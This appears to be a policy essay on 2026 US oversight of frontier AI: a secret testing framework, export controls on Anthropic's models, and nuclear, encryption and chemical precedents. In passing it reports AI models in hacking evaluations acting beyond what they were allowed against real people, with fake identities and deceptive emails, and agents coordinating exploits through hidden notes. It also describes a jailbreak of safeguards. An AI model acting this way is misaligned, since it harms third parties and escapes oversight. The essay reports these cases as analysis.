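Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had still not released the framework as of 10 September.

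On 4 August the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. It is unclear which of them take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. But the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Nor has it published a list of participants. Reports also conflict on how much the companies knew beforehand. Axios reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says they had not seen the details by the day of the meeting.

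Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Nolan's unnamed sources. They say it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access and limits use even by the developer's own staff. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That is a serious gap, because if testers later find a problem, a company can withdraw a closed model but not weights that people have already downloaded.

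The government was already reviewing models before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. So at least some large developers cooperate, though they had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

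### The order and the reporting duty compared

| | Reporting duty under Biden's order | Executive Order 14409 and its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or a very large cluster | A classified score for hacking ability |
| Timing | Plans for the next six months, every quarter, under BIS's proposal | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Information | Training plans, security of the weights, the company's test results, clusters | Direct access to the model |
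| Compulsion | A fine or prison for not answering | None |
| Secrecy | Public thresholds, confidential answers | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons; loss of control | Cyberattacks |

The reporting duty in BIS's 2024 proposal would have given the government much earlier notice than the June order does. For example, a developer might plan in January to start a training run on 1 June and give the finished model to trusted partners on 1 December. Under the proposal, the company would have notified BIS by mid-January. Under the order, it could wait until 1 November, more than nine months later, and still give the government the full 30 days. A company may ask earlier whether a model is covered, but if officials want versions that are nearly ready to launch, they are unlikely to learn much before then.

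Officials with direct access to a model can learn more than they would from a form its developer fills out. A developer that has tested badly, or has an interest in a good result, can honestly report that its model is harmless, and the NSA can check that claim. The NSA also knows things about American networks and foreign hackers that no company does, which is a decent argument for keeping part of the benchmark secret. Publishing the tasks would let developers train for them and would show adversaries what the government fears most.

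The choice of benchmark still decides who is covered, as CAISI's public scores show. A threshold of 50 per cent on the browser-exploit test would cover Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, which scored 41 per cent. A threshold of 60 per cent on the hacking puzzles would cover both, and GPT-5.5 has the higher score on that test. Developers can't plan for a threshold they can't see, whereas with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company could work out whether it would be covered before buying any chips.

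The NSA also cannot designate a model that no developer has brought to it. The framework relies on developers to come forward, so it works least well for companies that have something to hide or have never heard from the White House. A short compute report would fix this by giving officials a list of developers to contact. The administration has built the expensive part of an oversight system, with classified tests and expert staff, but left out the simple reporting that would let officials know when to use them.

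### What a hacking test leaves out

CAISI's agreements cover some biological and chemical risks, so the government does look at more than hacking. But those risks don't affect whether the June order covers a model, so a model that could help an amateur make a virus would not be covered if its hacking ability were mediocre.

Loss of human control falls outside these tests for another reason. Benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked, but not what it will do unasked, which also worries safety advocates. Nolan reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so they might behave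 better in ordinary use. Still, a high hacking score would not have predicted that a model would choose its own targets.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for the framework because it happened during testing of an unreleased model. The framework counts its 30 days back from a planned release, and a model that a company keeps for its own use has no release date. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began to leave notes for each other in an internal software store. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

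A hacking test still provides some evidence about the risk of loss of control. A model that is bad at breaking into computers would find it hard to escape from the ones it runs on, so a low score is reassuring. A high score doesn't show whether the model deceives its developers or behaves differently when there are signs that it is being watched. The test also doesn't measure skill at AI research, the ability that matters most to Senator Jim Banks.

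### Hawks, companies and the September accord

Banks and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute could welcome the June order without giving up a hawkish position, since the order is framed as a defence of American networks. But Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy that followed "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the most important technology in the world. He objected to the rules being voluntary as well as secret, which puts him closer to Americans for Responsible Innovation than to the White House. The group argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

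Adam Thierer, who had testified against Biden's order, disliked this one more. He told Nolan that the administration was heading for a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than its predecessor's. His criticism is fair on one point, because a company invited to cooperate with the NSA has no published rule that would let it tell when it has complied or go to court if officials ask for more. Smaller and open-weight developers also fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with unofficial government approval.

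The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither change would impose new duties on developers, so the administration could adopt both without dropping its opposition to regulation. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim objects more broadly that the public can't judge either the benchmarks or the results.

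On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that mentions alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The companies promised to monitor alignment during training and use, and to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An internal team and an outside auditor would check the controls, and both would report to a committee of each company's board.

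The accord covers much of what the June order leaves out, including the period before release. But the reports go to directors, not to the government. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the promises "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump still opposed legislation when he signed the accord.

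## Export law used against American models in June 2026

In his June order, Trump asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. Ten days after he signed it, his Commerce Secretary used export law to cut off everyone, including Americans, from two new American models. Export law is supposed to govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, which is much of its appeal to hawks who dislike domestic rules.

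### Eighteen days of controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their networks.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026). The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic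 linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

On Friday 12 June, after a day of tense phone calls, Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a named item or customer. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

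According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the exchange is accurate, Lutnick was deliberately using a power over exports to stop domestic sales.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also told the government that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

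David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, gave the administration's side, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. He argued that Anthropic could hardly call a hole in Fable's safeguards minor after promoting the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. That argument would be strong if the jailbreak Amazon found had unlocked most of what Mythos can do, but it seems to have unlocked very little.

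On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Until 26 June, the first letter had barred some of the engineers who might have helped fix the problem. Fable stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the controls ended.

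By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official research. Some of this continued existing work, but officials would learn more about how Anthropic's models behave than they would have from Biden's quarterly forms. Lutnick announced that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

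### Section 4817 and the military-intelligence rule

The Commerce Department had often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before publishing a broader rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letters are private and take effect at once, with no public comment period. Hawks had good reason to like that speed when the letters targeted Chinese customers.

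One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The same section describes a process of interagency consultation and public notice. On 18 June four House members, including the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a House hearing that there was no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

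Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model with Mythos's reported hacking skills could pose such a risk. But Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country, and the law firm knew of no precedent for using the rule that way.

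The department could argue that a ban on users from a few countries would fail because a Chinese agent can easily pose as a Canadian. But an agent can also pose as an American, or pay one to pass on the model's answers. The R Street Institute similarly argues that it is easy to fake a location online.

### Is using a model an export?

The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, which someone can copy and carry away. Fable users never receive the weights, but send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers. BIS had said in earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. In his letter, Lutnick assumed that BIS already had this power.

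Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the letter that covered foreigners inside the United States. The "deemed export" rule for these cases applies only when a company releases technology to a foreigner. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation to copy Fable. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. The possibility of distillation doesn't seem to deserve more weight than the possibility of this kind of reverse engineering.

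Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another route in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's answer could therefore qualify if it explained how to build a tool for cyberattacks, but Fable's advice on drafting a lease would not. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the two kinds of answer, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain".

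No court appears to have decided the question by early December. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers are informational materials, which sanctions law protects. The controls ended a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot. BIS has not renounced its reading of the law.

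### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, Mayer Brown reports, and called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. OpenAI had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. The general release followed on 9 July.

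OpenAI's other customers waited almost two weeks even though there was no public licence requirement. Legion could challenge an order, but it would be much harder to sue over a request that a company had agreed to, even if the company agreed because it had just watched Anthropic lose its main product.

### Who defended the order and who attacked it

Sacks is the clearest example of someone who opposed licensing at home but defended this use of export law. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that he had pushed for voluntary testing because he thought mandatory licences would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator. His positions can be reconciled, since an emergency order about a known fault is different from a permit that every developer needs in advance, but this is harder to argue once the Commerce Secretary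 talks about approving a model.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen may be a closer match. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation accused him of calling Biden's reporting requirement an existential threat to American AI while approving of export controls on Anthropic's models. The accusation, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, comes from an angry critic, so it is weak evidence of what Andreessen would support as general policy.

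Among supporters of chip controls, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the opposite view to Sacks. He considers targeted controls on access to models "prudent" but called the ban on access for foreigners inside the United States "absurd" in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). Interviewed by Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026), he complained that Canadians could not use Fable while loopholes let China get the chips used to make such models. He wanted predictable rules at home as well as stricter controls abroad. He argued that a large lead over China would give Washington time to write those rules carefully and to recover from mistakes.

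McGuire's argument is a hawkish version of Amodei's buffer argument, and it gives chip hawks a reason to accept domestic oversight. It is less clear how many of them agree. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but warned against hurting American companies and allies. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reported that Mike Rounds withheld judgment until he had a briefing. Elizabeth Warren asked why a president who wanted export controls on Anthropic would not put them on chips for China.

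Safety advocates were divided too. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if Fable's safeguards were easy to break, the risk could justify intervention. It added that a government willing to block models that can hack might also stop companies from fully automating AI research. Liron Shapira, who campaigns against advanced AI, welcomed the precedent even though he thought the government had acted spitefully and stupidly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to AI development, said he could not yet tell whether the order would do good or harm. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw a risk that companies would end up testing each other's models before the government allowed a release.

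In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the government's method but said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Adam Thierer, who had opposed Biden's reporting duty, called the order "truly outrageous" and refused to excuse it just because it targeted Anthropic.

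The episode also moved some members of Congress towards compulsory testing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said he would support a bill for mandatory reviews, according to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said the government shouldn't just trust private companies when the risk could be catastrophic, but neither he nor Gottheimer asked for reports on training compute.

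### Secret discretion and published thresholds

Biden's order set a published threshold and gave the government no power to stop a model. In June 2026 Anthropic had no published standard to check Fable against, and the letter took effect immediately. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability almost certainly did not exist yet. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said the model could do everything described in Amazon's report.

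A developer that expects this treatment has a reason to play down what its models can do. A confidential report carries little risk for a company if officials can only ask questions, but much more if they could respond by withdrawing its product. Anyone who wants honest reports therefore has an interest in clear limits on the power to halt a model.

However, compute reporting would probably not have prevented the June dispute. Officials already knew about Fable, and Anthropic says it had tested the safeguards with the government for weeks before the release. But the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's technique would score low for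 the ability it unlocked. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would then have been disagreeing about a specific score.

The case therefore supports a law on when officials may stop a model and how a company can appeal more than a threshold of 10^26 operations. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that the order made foreign customers distrust American AI and that Washington should regulate at home instead of denying access abroad. They describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, though it could use the shutdown to advertise it.

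Export law got Anthropic to fix the fault in less than three weeks, without new legislation. But the letter stopped American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have kept selling Fable to Americans, including criminals. If a laboratory kept a dangerous model in the United States and let only citizens and permanent residents use it, there might be no export to control.

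Free-market critics can reply that a new law would give officials another power to abuse. R Street warns that any future administration can now use the June precedent against a company it dislikes. A reporting law would not remove that danger, because section 744.22 would still apply. If Congress wanted developers to rely on published thresholds, it would also have to limit when BIS can send them a letter like Lutnick's.

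## Nuclear licensing and other historical comparisons

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic used an export rule to stop Americans from using a model in the United States. The government doesn't need this workaround for nuclear technology, because it licenses exports and domestic use separately. Supporters of AI oversight can argue that countries normally oversee at home the technologies they consider too dangerous to sell abroad. Nuclear power fits that claim well, but encryption doesn't. The rules for weapons and chemicals are closer to what Biden's order required.

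### How nuclear power came under licence

After Hiroshima, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the government's nuclear programme and barred private companies from using nuclear energy commercially. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), Congress justified this control by citing the bomb's destructive power and the need for secrecy.

The Cold War led Congress to start letting private companies build and run reactors, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first and win over countries that wanted electricity, and one member of the Atomic Energy Commission spoke of a "nuclear power race", according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). The Act required companies to get a construction permit and then an operating licence. Congress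 therefore began domestic licensing while it was trying to win a technological race with a hostile power, which weakens the argument that the race with China rules out domestic oversight.

Early oversight was fairly light. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and in 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry. Vance gave a similar warning about AI in Paris seventy years later. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, and the AEC granted the permit despite the reservations of its panel of outside safety experts.

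By the early 1970s critics were saying that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate the nuclear industry while also promoting it. In 1974 Congress gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The Commerce Department now has a similar conflict over AI, because it licenses the chip exports that its secretary has promoted. The FRONTIER Act would put its new AI security official in the same department.

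Fear that nuclear material would be stolen then led to stricter rules at home and abroad. After a wave of terrorist attacks in the early 1970s, experts warned that a group with stolen material might be able to build a bomb. The AEC and then the NRC tightened security at American plants, and the NRC also examined whether exports could help terrorists or spread nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set criteria for the NRC's export licences, according to the agency's *Governing Legislation*.

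Five parts of Title 10 of the federal regulations now do most of this work:

| Part | What it covers | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Licences to build and run reactors | NRC |
| 70 | Licences to hold plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium | NRC |
| 74 | Accounting for that material | NRC |
| 110 | Exports and imports of nuclear equipment and material | NRC |
| 810 | Sharing nuclear technology and assistance with foreign programmes | Department of Energy |

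BIS also licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, according to the Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance*. For an export of nuclear material, the State Department must get assurances from the foreign government that the buyer may receive it, as *Company Files for Part 110 Export License with NRC* explains.

The domestic and export systems share much of their paperwork. *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that ships a gram or more of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium to file a transaction report by the end of the next working day. The company uses the same report for domestic and foreign buyers. If any of the material goes missing, the company must tell the NRC within one hour of discovering the loss.

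### The 5,000-gram threshold

The strictest accounting rules apply to a "formula quantity", which is 5,000 grams or more on this measure:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium).

The uranium-235 counts only if it is in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. Suppose a company holds 2,500 grams of uranium-235 in that form and 1,200 grams of plutonium. Its total is

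2,500 + 2.5 × 1,200 = 5,500 grams,

which is above the threshold, although neither material would reach it alone.

A company licensed to hold and use a formula quantity of strategic special nuclear material must get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) approval for its accounting system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires a test with at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 5,000 grams. For the material that is easiest to steal and use in a weapon, the test must detect the loss within three working days. The company must also design its records so that two employees working together couldn't hide a theft. It must count all of its material every two months until the NRC is satisfied, and every six months after that. Reactors and some other sites follow different rules.

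Each count produces an "inventory difference", which is the amount that should be there minus the amount that is. If a company starts with 50,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 10,000, ships 15,000 and then finds 44,600, the difference is

(50,000 + 10,000 − 15,000) − 44,600 = 400 grams.

The company must investigate and report a difference that exceeds both 300 grams and three times the standard error of its measurements. With a standard error of 100 grams, the missing 400 grams would exceed both limits. A chip register could use the same subtraction, and it would be easier because chips are counted in whole numbers.

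The nuclear formula gives plutonium extra weight because a bomb needs less of it. Biden's order similarly set a lower compute threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations instead of 10^26, so each operation on biological data in effect counted a thousand times as much. But the order applied its threshold to each model separately, whereas the nuclear formula adds different materials together. A developer could have trained five models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, 4.5 × 10^26 in all, without reporting any of them.

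The larger difference is that AI developers keep getting more ability from each computing operation, while a gram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was in 1987, when the NRC wrote the detailed rules for formula quantities. An AI regulator therefore can't leave its threshold unchanged for decades, as the NRC can.

Companies need a licence to hold this material, so the NRC also knows whom to regulate before it applies the formula. The Biden administration had to use its threshold both to identify companies and to set their duties. The formula is therefore a good model for setting stricter duties in stages, but it does little to show that an oversight system can rely on a single number.

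### Free encryption at home

For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required exporters to get a licence from the State Department. At home, Americans could make, buy and use whatever encryption they liked. A country can therefore restrict exports of a technology for security reasons without overseeing it domestically. BIS also controls exports of many machine tools and sensors that Americans can use without notifying the agency.

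But the export rules had large effects inside the United States. Companies didn't want to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners, so they often sold the weaker one to everybody. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the Clinton administration used this reluctance to influence domestic products without restricting them directly. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, call the rules "de-facto domestic controls". Opponents of domestic AI regulation can cite encryption policy as a precedent, but it is also a precedent for Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

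The export rules also had a threshold, the length of the key in bits, and it aged badly. For years the government generally allowed exports only of products with keys of up to 40 bits. In January 1997 someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible combinations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so on the same equipment a 56-bit key would have taken

3.5 × 2^16 = about 229,000 hours, or 26 years.

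The administration had just raised the limit to 56 bits for products whose makers promised to give officials a way to obtain the key. By the end of the decade, a network of nearly 100,000 computers had broken a 56-bit key in less than a day.

In April 1993 the White House tried to get access to encrypted calls through the Clipper chip, which it hoped companies would build into their telephones. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the chip would start each conversation by sending a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted with another key known to the government. Two agencies would each hold part of the government's key and release it for a lawful wiretap. Companies disliked officials holding the keys, and researchers found serious flaws in the chip. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that had sponsored a lawsuit against the export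 rules.

The administration kept trying to persuade companies to give a spare key to a third party, if not to the government. In September 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, went further, telling senators that all encryption products made or imported for American use should have a spare-key feature. The House Intelligence Committee approved a similar requirement, but Vice President Al Gore said that Freeh's view was not the administration's policy, and Congress never passed it. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would allow exports of strong encryption without spare keys, with some exceptions, and it issued the rules in January 2000.

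Jarvis and Martin think the decisive reason for abandoning spare keys was the industry's argument that they would hurt American technology companies' growth abroad. They base this partly on about a dozen interviews with people involved, some of whom had reputations to protect, so their explanation is plausible but not certain. The export controls were also failing to keep strong encryption from foreigners. A 1999 study at George Washington University found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption. The State Department had refused to let Phil Karn, a programmer, export a disk of encryption code from a book that was already on sale overseas.

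Jensen Huang makes much the same commercial argument about chips, but it is weaker for chips because Huawei can't copy an Nvidia chip without advanced factories, whereas a foreign programmer could copy encryption software from a book. Encryption is a closer comparison for model weights, which anyone can download once a developer publishes them.

Clipper's failure is also weak evidence against compute reporting. The chip would have given officials a way to decrypt private conversations, while Biden's order required a few large companies to report on their training runs and tests. Some opponents of the encryption controls were willing to accept reporting. A 1997 bill from Senator Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, would have loosened export licensing and instead had companies describe their products to the Commerce Secretary within 30 days of exporting them.

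### Arms makers and chemical plants

David Feith told senators that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. The country also requires its own rocket makers to register with the State Department. The requirement covers anyone who manufactures weapons or other "defense articles" in the United States, even a single item on one occasion, according to FindLaw. *ITAR Part122*, an older edition of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that manufacturers who don't export "must nevertheless register". They renew the registration every year and pay a fee.

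The registration requirement for weapons makers is a domestic duty inside export law. It exists to tell the government who makes the weapons, and registering doesn't give a company the right to export anything. A hawk who compares advanced chips to weapons, as Feith and Jim Banks do, therefore has a precedent for a register of the companies that train the largest models. The precedent does not cover training plans or safety tests, because registration mainly collects information about the company. It also depends on the law treating the product as a weapon, and general-purpose AI models are mostly used for ordinary work.

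Chemical declarations are closer to compute reporting, and BIS already collects them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also covers ingredients with legitimate industrial uses. In 1998 Congress passed a law that let the government require declarations from American companies and inspect their sites, according to the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. BIS, then under another name, issued the first rules in December 1999. In 2006 it removed outdated requirements and added new ones, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

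The declaration threshold depends on the chemical. Schedule 3 chemicals are those that industry makes in large quantities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* applies to a site that makes more than 30 metric tons of one in a year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, which have fewer industrial uses, the thresholds in a 2003 edition of the Code start at one kilogram. Schedule 3 producers have to declare expected as well as past production, much as AI developers would have told BIS about training runs planned for the next six months.

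The chemical rules weaken the claim that reporting turns into licensing. More than 25 years after they began, a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals for ordinary industry still files a declaration instead of asking BIS for permission to make them. But filing can expose a plant to routine inspections, and a critic of compute reporting could fairly expect BIS to want inspections too.

### Who compares AI to nuclear technology

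In January 2026, Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Jensen Huang called the comparison lunacy in April, as NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip* reports. He rejected it again in a talk at Stanford, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*.

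Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, because a bomb has one purpose, while an H200 can recommend videos or help design a drug. Taken literally, Amodei's comparison would also justify far more than export controls, since no American company may own a nuclear weapon. That is largely consistent with Amodei's support for strict rules at home, but it is a problem for hawks who use the comparison to oppose chip sales and then object to a quarterly form for the companies with the most chips.

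Researchers usually compare AI with nuclear material or nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together deny chips to countries that don't join. O'Keefe thus treats domestic regulation and export controls as parts of the same bargain.

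*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium because both depend on an input that is hard to make and can be regulated. It proposes combining domestic rules with an international inspection agency, and predicts that the United States will tighten chip controls whatever happens to the rest of the plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

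Critics in Hatz's review object to nuclear comparisons because AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. AI is also digital and hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even the chips are harder to find at a border than uranium, because they aren't radioactive. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but anyone who wants to copy a nuclear rule still has to show that the differences don't matter for that rule.

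### Which differences matter

The most important difference for licensing is probably that nuclear technology began under state ownership. In 1954 a licence gave companies a freedom they had never had, and the government still owned the nuclear fuel and lent it to them. AI developers have always been free to train whatever they could afford, so a licence would restrict a freedom they already have. The companies' incentives also differed. Power companies approached nuclear energy cautiously, and the AEC had to offer them subsidies and free research. AI developers are racing each other, so delays and leaks of their plans would harm them more.

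Nuclear history also provides the best evidence for opponents of licensing. Walker and Wellock report that by the late 1980s the complexity of licensing seemed to be a major deterrent to building reactors. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got its construction permit in 1973, but New York State later refused to help plan for an emergency, and the owner agreed never to run the plant. High costs and public fear also contributed to the industry's troubles. But the licensing disputes were about permission to build and operate plants, not about accounting for uranium, so they are a much better argument against Romney's proposed licence than against the reports Biden required.

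Visible catastrophes explain only part of nuclear regulation. Hiroshima made government control of nuclear technology easy to justify, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site. But reactor licensing began 25 years before that accident, and officials tightened the rules against theft because they feared terrorists would build a bomb, though none had. Congress could likewise require reports about AI before a disaster. Agreeing on a licence would be harder, because nobody has shown what an AI catastrophe looks like as clearly as the bomb showed what uranium could do.

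The chemical declarations are based on a treaty, and AI has no equivalent. A treaty makes reporting easier to defend to American companies, because their foreign competitors have to report too. An AI treaty is unlikely soon. Hatz cites research arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international nuclear control, in 1946, because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, and China could say the same of any AI treaty built on chip controls. But Congress can act without a treaty, as it did when it required licences for reactors well before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

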